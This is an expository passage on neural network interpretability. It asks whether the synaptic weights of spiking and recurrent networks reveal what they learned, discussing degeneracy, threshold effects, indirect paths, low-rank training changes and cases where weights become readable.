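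Qian and Pehlevan analyse an extreme case, a memory task in which a linear network receives a number and has to output it after a fixed delay. The output at other times doesn't matter, so the weights have to satisfy only one equation, and a network of 100 neurons has 10,200 weights. Some solutions hold the number in one long-lasting pattern of activity. Others pass it along a chain of neurons that amplifies it just in time for the output.

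### Why silence demands so little

A threshold lets the weights vary even more without changing behaviour, because a neuron stays silent whether its input is just below the threshold or far below it. Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020) analyse this effect in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, for neurons that emit a continuous firing rate equal to the weighted sum of their inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise.

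In their simplest example, a neuron has two inputs with weights w₁ and w₂. It has to respond with 1 when both inputs are 1, and stay silent when the first is 1 and the second is −1, which one can think of as a rate below some baseline. The response requires that

w₁ + w₂ = 1

and the silence only that

w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0

Without the threshold, the second sum would have to be exactly 0, and the only solution would be w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. The threshold also allows other weights, such as 0 and 1 or −3 and 4. The solutions form a line that starts at (0.5, 0.5) and goes on forever.

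Biswas and Fitzgerald analyse a recurrent network one neuron at a time, since a neuron's steady response depends only on its incoming weights and the activity of the neurons that send it input. They call a direction in weight space constrained if a required response fixes the weights' position along it, semi-constrained if a required silence only limits that position on one side, and unconstrained if no requirement affects it.

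The same distinction applies to spiking neurons. A spike at an exact time gives an equation, whereas silence gives only an inequality, because the potential can take any value below the threshold. If the task specifies how many spikes a neuron must fire but not when, the spikes also give only inequalities.

In a digit network, a neuron that represents 7s should stay silent for roughly nine images out of ten. In the threshold-linear model, 10 required responses and 90 required silences leave 10 constrained directions, 90 semi-constrained ones and 684 unconstrained ones. If the images had nothing in common (were orthogonal), random weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero would have a one-in-two chance of producing each silence, and would produce all 90 about once in 10^27 attempts. Infinitely many sets of weights can therefore meet the requirements even though almost every random set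 fails.

A test that checks only which digit the network outputs allows even more variation in the weights. All 313,600 weights can shift slightly in any direction without changing any answer, provided that the input spikes stay the same and none of the 10,000 test images produces a tie or leaves a potential exactly at threshold.

Behaviour can still constrain some weights. In the example with two inputs, w₂ is at least 0.5 in every solution, so the second synapse must exist and be excitatory. Biswas and Fitzgerald call such a synapse "certain". The first synapse can be excitatory, inhibitory or absent. But if biology limits the size of the weights so that √(w₁² + w₂²) is less than 1, w₁ must be positive too.

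### Searching for circuits that work

A well-known demonstration of degeneracy comes from a model of the neural circuit that drives the pyloric rhythm in a lobster's stomach. In this rhythm, three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, reduced the circuit to three spiking neurons and seven inhibitory synapses. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, including zero.

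About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then required 15 features, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between them, to fall within the range they had recorded in 99 real lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of all those tested. Among these, six of the seven synapses still took every strength tested, including zero. The seventh, between the neurons LP and PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, although strengths up to 100 were tested. It is weak in real animals too. They also picked three circuits and, for each, collected the hundreds of others that matched it to within 10% on all 15 features. In these groups, most synapses still covered the full range of strengths.

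The neurons varied as well as the synapses, so differences in the neurons can explain some of the variation in synaptic strength. A later study of the same model, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, found that the synapses matter less to this rhythm than the neurons' own ion channels. Weights may have less freedom to vary in a network whose skill is stored entirely in them. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can show how much real nervous systems vary. Their doubt is reasonable for lobsters, but it doesn't affect the finding that the simulated circuits are degenerate.

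Saini and Narayanan applied a similar method to a much larger spiking network, a model of the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The network has 4,330 neurons of four types and receives 700 spike trains. Its task is pattern separation, or turning similar inputs into less similar outputs. The researchers made 20,000 versions that differed only in eight randomly drawn weights, one for each type of connection. They gave each version 11 input patterns, which changed from one random pattern to another in steps of 10%, and used two measures of how similar the outputs were, with four criteria for each measure. Only 47 versions, or 0.23%, met all eight criteria.

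The weights of those 47 networks ranged over much of the space searched. Only one of the 28 pairs of weights showed a fairly strong correlation. For that pair, the networks had to balance the output cells' excitation from outside against their inhibition from one type of interneuron, the HIPP cell. However, weak correlations between pairs don't exclude a relationship among three or more weights, and 47 networks are probably too few to reveal one.

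The successful networks also worked in different ways. In one, the connections to the mossy cells were so weak that these cells never fired, while in others with very similar output they were active. Removing all the basket cells, which inhibit the output cells, badly damaged pattern separation in all 47 networks, but removing all the mossy cells or all the HIPP cells did serious damage in some networks and almost none in others.

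This is good evidence of degeneracy in a spiking network, but each network had only eight adjustable weights, and the researchers found the solutions by random search rather than training.

### Training from different starting points

Even if many solutions exist, training could lead to similar weights each time. Huang and colleagues tested this with 3,400 recurrent networks whose neurons produce continuous values between −1 and 1 instead of spikes. Each network learned one of four tasks: remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating sine waves, or keeping track of a position from speed and direction. For each version of a task, 50 networks started from different random weights and trained until they reached the same low error.

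The researchers then compared the networks' weights, allowing for renumbering of the neurons, and how their activity changed over time. They also tested the networks on longer trials or delays than in training and measured how much their errors varied.

| Change | Variation in weights | Variation in activity | Variation in errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More | Less | Less |
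| Training that reshapes the network more | More | Less | More |
| Larger network | Less | Less | Less |
| Penalty favouring sparse or simple weights | Less | Less | Less |

When networks learn the same task, their activity is more alike if the task is harder, because there are fewer ways to solve it. But their weights also move further from their random starting points and end up further apart, which makes it harder to recognise a skill by its weights.

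The result for larger networks looks more encouraging, but part of it may come from the distance measure, which divides by the number of weights so that networks of different sizes can be compared. If the typical difference between corresponding weights stayed the same, the undivided distance would grow only with the square root of that number, so the division makes larger networks look more alike. The largest networks also had only 512 neurons.

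Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that ordinary training often produces only one kind of solution. They trained 40 non-spiking networks to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. All 40 stored the running total as a position along a line of nearly stable states. When the researchers penalised a new network for having activity similar to an earlier one's, it learned to do the task with oscillations. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, since networks with similar activity can have different weights.

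On other tasks, ordinary training does find several mechanisms. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 non-spiking networks to switch between four rhythms. A network could switch rhythms by activating different neurons, shifting its average level of activity, or changing the relative timing of its neurons. Which of these it used for a given pair of rhythms varied between training runs. However, in all 20 networks the slowest rhythm had a largely separate group of neurons.

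Spiking networks share the causes of degeneracy found in these networks, since their neurons are interchangeable and they usually have more weights than the task requires. The trends in the table may not hold for spiking networks, however. They are most likely to hold for those trained with surrogate gradients, which learn in much the same way. STDP works differently and could produce weights that are either more or less alike.

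### Removing part of a weight table

It is also possible to start from a single trained network and make large changes to its weights without affecting what it does. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, did this in non-spiking networks with the Schur decomposition, which rewrites a table of recurrent weights W as

W = QTQᵀ

Q is a rotation that replaces individual neurons with patterns of activity across all of them. The numbers on and next to the diagonal of T determine how each pattern persists, fades or oscillates by itself. The numbers further above the diagonal are couplings, through which one pattern drives another. Dräger divided the patterns into a leading group, which fades most slowly, and a secondary group. Dräger then set one block of couplings to zero, converted T back into ordinary weights, and ran the network without retraining it.

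One network of 72 neurons had learned to memorise eight symbols and repeat them continually. Deleting the couplings within the secondary group left the network's accuracy at 1.00, while deleting those from the secondary group to the leading group reduced it to about 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In a second network that had solved the same task under a constraint on its weights, all these couplings were close to zero, and deleting them made no difference.

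In networks trained to generate sine waves, deleting the couplings within the secondary group raised the error from 0.004 to about 2.1, on a scale where always guessing the average gives 1. So whether a change to the weights is harmless depends on the task and on the solution that training found. An analyst can undo renumbering with a general rule, but has to test for this kind of redundancy by changing the weights and running the network.

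Dräger tested only a few small networks and points out that the harmless couplings may affect only patterns that the task never uses. In that case, they would be like the weight on a pixel that is black in every image. That weight has no effect, but it would start to matter if the pixel lit up. The same calculation is possible for a spiking network's weights, but the blocks may mean less there because each neuron's all-or-nothing threshold mixes the patterns.

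### Agreement on a narrow test

Many of these networks may not behave in the same way, and researchers may have tested them on too few inputs to notice. *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) provides good evidence for this. Its simplest network has two non-spiking neurons and four weights. The neurons start with activities of 1 and 0 and have to reach 0 and 1 at time 10. The researchers trained 10,000 copies, starting from random weights. Training checked the networks only at time 10, when their activities agree. After that, some settle close to the target, some keep circling past it, and others pass through it and fade to zero.

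They also trained 400 larger networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses and must then produce its own pulse after the same interval. All the networks did this correctly for the training intervals, which were between 20 and 50 time steps. When the interval was longer than 50 steps, one network responded before the second pulse arrived. Another responded a second time if it received an extra pulse after its first response. The 400 networks fell into a handful of types, and a network's activity on the training inputs predicted its type better than chance, but not perfectly.

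So some of the apparent degeneracy comes from narrow tests. The different weights of these networks produced differences in behaviour that nobody had looked for. How to choose inputs that reveal such differences is a question for behavioural probing.

Stricter tests don't seem to make the weights converge. In the lobster model, requiring circuits to match 15 measured features, rather than just the right order of bursts, removed almost nine-tenths of them, but six of the seven synapses kept their full range of strengths. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports something similar for non-spiking models of the same rhythm. A loose criterion admitted circuits with eight different orders of events. Adding a requirement for similar timing left only one order, but 7 of the 15 network parameters still spanned more than 94% of their allowed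 range.

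## Why can the effect of a synapse not be judged from its size?

The effect of one synapse in a spiking network depends on what many others are doing. Even with every weight, threshold and delay on file, one therefore can't read the network by finding the large weights, working out what each one does, and adding up the results. That method works for checking an electricity bill because each appliance adds a fixed amount whatever the others are doing.

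### Three synapses and a threshold

Suppose three spikes reach a neuron at the same moment, each through a synapse with a weight of 0.6, and the neuron's threshold is 1.0. The potential rises to 1.8 and the neuron fires. Any two of the synapses would be enough, since together they raise the potential to 1.2, but with only one it reaches 0.6 and the neuron does not fire. Removing one synapse at a time, and restoring it before removing the next, therefore has no effect on whether the neuron fires, even though it fires only because of these synapses.

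Whether a synapse affects the neuron's firing depends on which other inputs are active. Each of the three inputs decides whether the neuron fires when exactly one of the other two is active, and makes no difference when both or neither are.

If the weights change to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the neuron still fires for any two inputs and never for one, because the weakest pair adds up to 1.1 and the strongest synapse can't reach the threshold alone. The first synapse is almost twice as strong as the third, but they have the same role. Raising the third weight by 0.1 doesn't change when the neuron fires, but raising the first by 0.1 brings it to the threshold, so the neuron starts to fire for that input alone.

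The same steps can slow training. *Learning recurrent dynamics in spiking networks* (2018) describes recurrent networks that learned to follow target patterns of activity. Training their spiking rates took many more rounds than training the summed input to each neuron, because a small change in the weights had no immediate effect on the spikes if it was too small to bring a neuron to its threshold.

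In a busy network, random input keeps each neuron's potential moving up and down. An extra 0.1 usually makes no difference, but sometimes it arrives when the potential is just below threshold and makes the neuron fire. Averaged over many moments, the neuron's chance of firing therefore rises smoothly with its input rather than in steps, and a small extra input raises that chance roughly in proportion to the input's size. Theorists use this to approximate a spiking network with a linear one.

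### Around the loops

A neuron's spike affects its direct targets, whose spikes affect their own targets, and in a recurrent network some of these effects return to where they started. For small changes around steady firing, we can add them all up. Let W be the table of weights, G the table of gains (how much each neuron's firing rate rises per unit of input), and u a small extra input to some of the neurons. The firing rates then change by

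Δr = Gu + GWGu + GWGWGu + …

The first term is the direct response to the extra input. The second is the response after the signal crosses one synapse, the third after it crosses two, and so on. If the network is stable, the series adds up to (I − GW)⁻¹Gu, where I is the identity matrix. Changing a single weight changes every path through that synapse, so it can alter the influence of almost any neuron on almost any other.

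*Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues, 2017) derives such a sum for neurons that spike at random, with a probability that depends on their input. In its simplest example, neuron 1 excites neurons 2 and 3, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2. A spike in neuron 1 briefly makes neuron 2 more likely to fire, then less likely than before the spike, even though the synapse from neuron 1 to neuron 2 is purely excitatory.

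Brinkman and colleagues also simulated a network of 1,000 neurons in which each possible connection existed with a probability of 20%. Between any two neurons, there are on average about 40 paths through one other neuron and about 8,000 paths through two. They picked three neurons, which had four synapses among them. Three of the synapses had nearly the effect expected from their weights. The fourth was excitatory, but its effect soon turned inhibitory because of the indirect paths.

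How much the indirect paths matter depends on how strong the synapses are. If the typical weight is inversely proportional to the number of inputs a neuron receives, the indirect effects nearly cancel out in a large network. If the weight shrinks only with the square root of that number, as experiments on cultured neural tissue suggest, the total effect of one neuron on another differs from the direct effect by up to about half the weight of a typical synapse. Making the network larger doesn't reduce this difference.

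### When a simpler model is good enough

Average connection strengths can sometimes predict average activity well. In *Targeting operational regimes of interest in recurrent neural networks*, Ekelmans, Kraynyukova and Tchumatchenko (2023) simulated networks of 4,000 excitatory and inhibitory leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They then replaced each population with a single firing rate that grows as a power of its input, with an exponent between 2 and 4. The simplified model matched the spiking simulations at rates up to about 10 spikes per second when the input changed slowly.

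Because the response is curved, a linear approximation works only for small changes. Over a wider range, more input can even mean less firing. Ekelmans and colleagues found networks in which the excitatory neurons fire less as the external input to the whole network grows, because the inhibitory neurons receive more of it. This can happen if

r > J_II / J_EI

where r is the external input to the inhibitory neurons divided by that to the excitatory ones, J_II is the strength with which inhibitory neurons inhibit one another, and J_EI is the strength with which they inhibit excitatory neurons. The network's own excitatory synapses don't appear in the condition at all, although they affect how much input it takes before the decline begins. The researchers used the decline to make a network compute exclusive or. Two inputs together drove the excitatory neurons less than either did alone.

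So a reader can deduce something important from the connection strengths, but only by combining them in the right formula. The method also treats all neurons in a population as alike. The behaviour of a network trained to recognise digits depends on which neuron connects to which, and two population averages do not show that.

Linear approximations also tend to fail when many spikes arrive together, or when the network is close to switching between two stable states. *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf, 2024) found that treating many small input spikes as smooth random noise also fails for neurons that start their spikes very abruptly. Such a neuron spends so little time in the upswing of its own spike that too few input spikes arrive during it to average over.

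Engelken and colleagues varied only how abruptly the neurons start their spikes. As the onset became sharper, the networks' sensitivity to tiny disturbances rose and then fell, and in networks without strong excitation it eventually disappeared. The firing rates and the irregularity of the spikes hardly changed. How strongly a network reacts to a small change can therefore depend on a property of its neurons that does not appear in the weights or in ordinary firing statistics.

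### One spike more or less

The smallest effect a synapse can have on another neuron's output is to add or remove one spike. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) estimated from recordings in rat cortex that one extra spike in a neuron leads to about 28 more spikes in the neurons it connects to.

Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, removed one spike from simulated networks of up to 100,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, all inhibitory, with about 1,000 inputs each. The overall firing rate barely changed, because the missing inhibition allowed about one extra spike elsewhere. But the exact pattern of activity soon became completely different. At 10 spikes per second, the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed networks grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every 0.11 milliseconds.

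The same networks returned to their original pattern of activity when a disturbance to the membrane potentials was small enough. Whether a disturbance dies out or spreads depends on its size and direction, and smaller disturbances can spread in larger networks. Sometimes a single spike failing to cross one synapse was enough to switch the network to a different pattern of activity.

A change to a weight acts every time the sending neuron fires, so it has many chances to add or remove a spike. The change may then alter the timing of nearly every later spike without affecting what the network does. Diehl and Cook's network scores almost the same whichever random input spikes it receives. London and colleagues conclude that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, because exact spike times would be too fragile. A network whose behaviour depends on precise timing, like Di Paolo's robot,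 is less protected against these timing changes.

Experiments on living animals have given different results for how far the effect of a few spikes spreads. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used light to add a few spikes to one neuron at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the recorded neighbours fired more and fewer than 1% fired less. Only about 5–8% of nearby pairs of such neurons have a direct connection, so much of the effect must have travelled through other neurons. The responses varied greatly between trials, and the 15% emerged only from averages over 100 trials or more. Earlier work in mice had found an influence on fewer than 1% of neighbours, and strong local inhibition.

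The best case for judging a synapse by its size comes from *Single spikes drive sequential propagation and routing of activity* (Riquelme, Hemberger and colleagues, 2023), which models turtle cortex with 100,000 spiking neurons and bases their connection strengths on measurements. A typical excitatory neuron has about 750 connections to other excitatory neurons, and about two of these are strong enough to bring the receiving neuron from rest almost to threshold. One spike in a randomly chosen neuron often set off a chain of spikes through the same neurons in much the same order across trials.

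The researchers then removed some of the connections between excitatory neurons. One spike still reliably activated at least ten other excitatory neurons in 75% of simulations when they kept only the strongest 0.3% of these connections, but never did so when they kept only the weakest 90%. In this network, a reader who picked out the largest weights would find the routes along which single spikes travel.

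However, the reader couldn't tell which routes a spike would take on a given occasion. A single strong inhibitory spike at the entrance to one branch at least halved the branch's chance of activation in 74% of simulations, and blocked it entirely in 26%. Setting off two chains at once activated fewer neurons than setting them off separately. With only strong connections left, a spike often activated more neurons reliably than in the full network, because the weak excitatory synapses had together raised background activity and driven the inhibitory neurons. The reader couldn't predict this effect from the sign and size of any one weak synapse.

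### Small changes in many places

Learning can also work entirely through changes that are too small to notice in individual weights. Suppose 1,000 inputs to a neuron are active together, and their weights vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their sum then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2. If learning adds 0.01 to each weight, each change is only a tenth of the standard deviation of the weights, but the sum increases by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If the neuron needs a total of 8 to fire, a random set of weights reaches it about 0.6% of the time before learning and 74% of the time afterwards.

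An observer who knows which 1,000 weights to average can detect the change, because the average of 1,000 such weights normally varies by only about 0.003. Without that knowledge, the change is hard to find, because it shifts the average of all 313,600 weights by 0.00003, while chance alone shifts that average by about 0.00018.

*Stochastic synaptic dynamics under learning* (Stubenrauch, Auer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a spiking network that stores memories in this way. In the main example, 200 input neurons connect to 4,000 excitatory neurons. To store a memory, 10 of the input neurons (the cue) fire rapidly while an outside signal drives 400 of the excitatory neurons (the target), and STDP strengthens the synapses between the two groups more than the rest. The model then rescales the weights into each neuron to restore their previous average. After many memories, the overall spread of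 the weights also becomes constant, so storing another memory changes neither the average nor the spread.

The memory is a slightly higher average weight among the 4,000 synapses from the cue's 10 input neurons to the target's 400 excitatory neurons, out of 800,000 synapses in total. An observer who knows the cue can find the target by adding up the weights from those 10 inputs to each excitatory neuron and picking the 400 neurons with the largest sums. This direct reading of the weights works until later memories have erased the difference. Without the cue, there are about 2 × 10^16 possible groups of 10 among the 200 input neurons. Statistical methods could narrow the search, but a single weight does not indicate which group it belongs to.

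### The same histogram, a different network

A histogram of the weights shows how many synapses have each weight, but not which ones. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1.0 has two synapses, with weights of 1.2 and 0.2. It responds to the input with the larger weight. Swapping the weights makes it respond to the other input but doesn't change the histogram.

In *Training Spiking Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, Hong (2017) ran a similar test on a trained network of 310 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in three layers, which misclassified less than 3% of the MNIST test digits. Hong compared the network's responses to digits and to scrambled images, in which each pixel took its brightness from the same position in a randomly chosen digit. The scrambled images therefore had the right average brightness at every point but no shape. The network fired about 160 spikes for a digit and about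 60 for a scrambled image.

Hong then shuffled the weights within each neuron, so every neuron kept the same set of weights but on different synapses. The network now fired about 250 spikes for both kinds of image. It had lost its preference for digits and was more active than before, so the histogram of weights did not even determine how much the network fired.

The experiment was brief. It used one network and counted spikes rather than testing accuracy again. Training had also adjusted the conduction delays, so moving the weights probably separated many of them from the delays they had been trained with. Still, a network that tells digits from noise can clearly have the same weight histogram as one that doesn't, so a reader can't tell them apart from the histogram alone.

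*Complexity without chaos* (2012) reports a similar result for a non-spiking recurrent network that had learned to produce stable patterns of activity. Shuffling its recurrent weights among the existing connections destroyed the stability. In all ten networks examined, training also made the weight histogram less bell-shaped and increased the typical size of a weight. A histogram can therefore be evidence that training took place, and perhaps of what kind, but it doesn't reveal what the network learned.

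### Subtracting the starting weights

An analyst who has the weights from before training can subtract them from the final weights. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the difference is 0.01 for each of those synapses and zero for all others, so the group that was almost invisible in the final weights is now obvious.

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, applied this to recurrent networks of 256 neurons that exchange continuous firing rates instead of spikes. They wrote the final weights as

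W = W₀ + ΔW

where W₀ is the random starting table and ΔW is what training added. The networks learned three tasks: remembering the sign of the latest pulse on two channels, judging one of two noisy signals according to a cue, and comparing two pulses separated by a delay. Unless the starting weights were very weak, they dominated the final table. The total size of ΔW also stayed about the same in larger networks, while that of W₀ grew with the square root of the number of neurons, so the larger the network, the better the final weights hide what training changed.

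ΔW, the change that training made to the weights, had a simple structure. Any table of numbers can be written as a sum of components in which each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The table's rank is the smallest number of components needed, which can be as high as 256 for a table of 256 × 256 weights. Schuessler and colleagues kept only the largest few components of ΔW, added them to W₀, and ran the network. Between 2 and 10 components were enough to bring the error below 5% of its initial value. Six components can be specified with about 3,000 numbers, compared with 65,536 for the full ΔW.

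They explain this with a linear network that has one input and one output. At the start of training, the change in the weights is proportional to

Bᵀw (Bm)ᵀ, with B = (I − W₀)⁻¹

where m holds the weights from the input and w those to the output. B is the sum over all paths through the starting network, as in the series for a small extra input. The first change to the synapse from neuron j to neuron i is therefore proportional to how strongly the input reaches j, multiplied by how strongly i affects the output, with all indirect paths included. This is a single component, however many neurons there are. Tasks with only a few inputs and outputs need only a few components.

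The formula also shows why ΔW isn't a complete record of what the network learned. Training fits the changes to the paths already in W₀. When the researchers shuffled W₀ and added the original ΔW, performance collapsed unless the starting weights had been very weak. An analyst can use ΔW to find where training changed the network, but the effect of those changes still depends on the random weights around them.

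*Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* (2023) extends the idea from two snapshots to the whole course of learning, again in networks that don't spike. It stacks the weight tables from successive trials and describes them with a few components that they all share.

There is less evidence for spiking networks. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a network whose low-rank connections were designed, not trained. In Stubenrauch and colleagues' network, a new memory changes the average weight in each of four groups of synapses, defined by whether a synapse comes from the cue and whether it leads to the target. These four average changes form a block matrix with a rank of at most 2, but individual weights also change randomly. Surrogate gradients add up products much like those in Schuessler and colleagues' formula, so low-rank changes are plausible when a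 task has few inputs and outputs. There is less reason to expect them in digit recognition, which has 784 inputs.

Sometimes learning is strong enough to show in the final weights alone. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines the eigenvalues of a recurrent weight table, which are the factors by which certain patterns of activity grow or shrink when they pass through the weights once. In a random table, the eigenvalues fill a disc. In a linear network trained to classify four inputs, one eigenvalue left the disc when the learning signal was strong compared with the randomness of the weights. With a weaker signal, the network still learned, but no eigenvalue stood out. An outlier shows that training amplified some pattern, but the analyst still has to find out what the pattern is for.

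Learning can also produce a visible pattern in the weights of a spiking network. The recurrent weights in *Learning spatiotemporal signals using a recurrent spiking network that discretizes time* (2019) developed a diagonal structure during training. The diagonal is visible only if the weight matrix lists the neurons in a suitable order, and a random order would scatter it.

Comparing the weights before and after training requires a record of the initial weights. An engineer can often recreate them from the stored random seed, but no such record exists for an animal's brain. If a network learns with frozen weights, the difference is zero.

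### Too many combinations

If single synapses are uninformative, testing them in groups could show how they act together, but there are too many groups to test them all. Diehl and Cook's 313,600 weights form about 4.9 × 10^10 pairs. A computer that needed one second to remove a pair and test the network would take about 1,560 years to test every pair. Many computers working in parallel could shorten this, but there are also about 5 × 10^15 groups of three, and the number of all possible groups has more than 94,000 digits.

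Even a complete list of pairs could miss synapses that matter jointly. With four simultaneous inputs of 0.6 instead of three, the neuron reaches 2.4 and falls silent only when three synapses are lost, so removing any one or two would appear harmless. There are fair ways to share credit among parts that work together, but calculating the shares exactly also means testing a huge number of combinations.

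Most of these combinations are probably unimportant, and nobody needs the full list to understand a network. But it is hard to know which synapses to group together. In Stubenrauch and colleagues' network, knowing the cue and target narrows 800,000 synapses to one group of 4,000, but an observer has to learn the cue from a record of the training or by watching the network's activity.

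## When do the weights reveal what was learned?

Weights can reveal a good deal about what a network learned if the reader knows enough about the neurons they connect. In the easiest cases, the reader only needs to know what each input represents.

### Weights that look like digits

In Diehl and Cook's network, a neuron's 784 weights look like a digit when arranged in the same 28 × 28 grid as the input pixels. Musacchio gets the same effect from a smaller network in *Implementing a minimal spiking neural network for MNIST pattern recognition using nervos*. That network has 784 inputs connected directly to 80 output neurons, and it learned the digits 0 to 5 from 500 images. All 62,720 weights start at 1, so each neuron's picture starts as a uniform square, and digit shapes emerge during training.

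Digit-like patterns emerge in the weights because the neurons compete. At each time step, only the neuron with the highest potential can fire, and only its synapses change. If a neuron happens to win for a few 3s, STDP keeps its weights high for the pixels that are bright in those images and lowers them for the dark background. The neuron then has an advantage for other 3s, so it wins for many of those too, and its weights come to resemble an average 3.

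The picture is easy to read because every weight belongs to a pixel whose position we know. If we shuffled the pixels the same way in every image, the network would learn just as well, since nothing in it depends on which pixels are neighbours. But the weights would look like noise to anyone who didn't know how the pixels were shuffled.

Even when a neuron's weights form a clear picture, its label comes from watching the network run, as in Diehl and Cook's network. In Musacchio's network, each neuron takes the label of the last training image it won. A person who sees a 3 in the weights can guess the label, but if the picture looks like something between a 3 and a 5, the label depends on which of the two the neuron won last. Musacchio also makes one picture for each digit by adding the weights of all the neurons with that label, so those pictures depend on recorded responses.

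### One layer further in

If a network has a middle layer, the weights into an output neuron connect it to other neurons instead of pixels. Thresholds make it unreliable to trace these weights back to the pixels by multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the results.

The earlier "A or B" and "A and B" neurons both have weights of 0.6. Suppose the "or" neuron excites an output neuron with a weight of 1, the "and" neuron inhibits it with a weight of −1, and the output neuron has a threshold of 0.5. If the spikes arrive together, the output neuron fires when exactly one of A and B is active. It depends on both inputs, but the traced weight from A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0, and the traced weight from B is also 0, so if A and B were pixels, a picture of the output neuron's traced weights would be blank.

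A neuron in a middle layer may also respond to several unrelated things, in which case no single picture or label would describe it correctly. Jaffard, Mezzadri and colleagues mention in *Spiking Neural Models for Decision-Making Tasks with Learning* (2025) that neurons could respond this way in an earlier version of their network, which had middle layers.

### A proof that the weights become readable

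Jaffard and colleagues prove that the weights become readable in the network they analyse in detail, which has no middle layer. The network learns to sort objects into categories. In an online experiment that people also took part in, the objects were rockets, and each input neuron stood for one feature, such as a particular shape of head or fins. Each category has one output neuron, and the first to fire a set number of spikes decides the answer. Output neurons fire at random, at a rate proportional to the weighted sum of their recent input. They have no firing threshold, so the effects of different synapses simply add up.

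The proof depends on how well each input distinguishes a category from the others, which the researchers measure as

d = (average firing rate for objects in the category) − (average firing rate for objects in other categories)

The weights into each output neuron are positive and add up to 1. After each object, the network updates a running score for every input and sets each weight proportional to the exponential of its input's score. With enough training and long enough presentations, the inputs with the highest d share nearly all the weight equally. If fin shape is the only feature that separates two categories, each output neuron ends up with almost all of its weight on the input for its category's fins, so a reader can state the learned rule from the weights.

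The weights approach this limit quickly. Apart from random errors, the ratio of the next-best input's weight to the best input's is about

e^(−η₀ δ √M)

where M is the number of training objects, δ is the difference in d between the two inputs, and η₀ sets the speed of learning. If η₀δ is 0.5, the ratio is about 8% after training on 25 objects and 0.7% after training on 100.

However, this network is readable partly because it can learn so little. Suppose a category contains the rockets that have a pointed head or large fins but not both, and all combinations are equally common. Each feature then occurs as often inside the category as outside it, so d is zero for every input and all the weights end up equal. The weights correctly indicate that no feature predicts the category on its own, but the network can't solve the task.

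### Translating time into brightness

Researchers have also found a way to read weights that vary over time. In *A novel method for extracting interpretable knowledge from a spiking neural classifier*, Jeyasothy, Sundaram and colleagues (2019) trained a network on MNIST with five input neurons per pixel, each with a different preferred brightness. Each input neuron fires once, and it fires earlier the closer the pixel is to its preferred brightness. The inputs connect directly to ten output neurons, and the first output neuron to fire gives the answer. Each of the 39,200 weights is a curve over time, and the network uses the curve's value when the input spike arrives.

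The curves describe milliseconds, which mean little to a reader. But the brightness of a pixel determines when its input neurons fire, so one can replace time with brightness. For each pixel and each digit, the researchers calculate

ψ(x) = (1/θ) Σ w_r(s_r) · ε(t₀ − s_r)

Here x is the brightness, s_r is when input neuron r fires for that brightness, and w_r(s_r) is its weight at that time. The function ε gives the spike's effect at a fixed later time t₀, and θ is the output neuron's threshold. The sum includes only spikes that arrive before t₀. The result is a curve showing how strongly each brightness level of a pixel counts for or against a digit. For one pixel, brightness between 0.4 and 0.6 or between 0.75 and 0.88 counts in favour of a 7.

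Adding these values over all the pixels gives a score for each digit. For one image of a 7, the score was 1.40 for 7 and 1.04 for 3, the runner-up. Choosing the digit with the highest score classified 92.20% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.30% for the network itself. On ten smaller datasets, the translation lost between 0 and 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that the translation and the network make the same mistakes. Still, the formula comes from the network's own equations, which makes it more trustworthy than a separate model trained to imitate the network. Its main approximation is to compare all the output neurons at the same time t₀, whereas the network responds as soon as one fires. Jeyasothy and colleagues chose t₀ by trying values on data. A reader also needs the thresholds and the rule that turns brightness into spikes. The method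 can't handle a middle layer.

### Patterns that appear after sorting the neurons

In recurrent networks, most weights connect neurons whose roles nobody assigned. Recording the neurons' activity can reveal those roles, and a pattern may then become visible in the weights.

A good example is a set of recurrent spiking networks, each with 240 excitatory and 60 inhibitory neurons, trained on a task that mice can learn. Each network received input from films of drifting dots and had to report at every moment whether all the dots were moving in the same direction or only 15% of them were. After training the networks with surrogate gradients, the researchers sorted the neurons by which kind of motion made them fire more.

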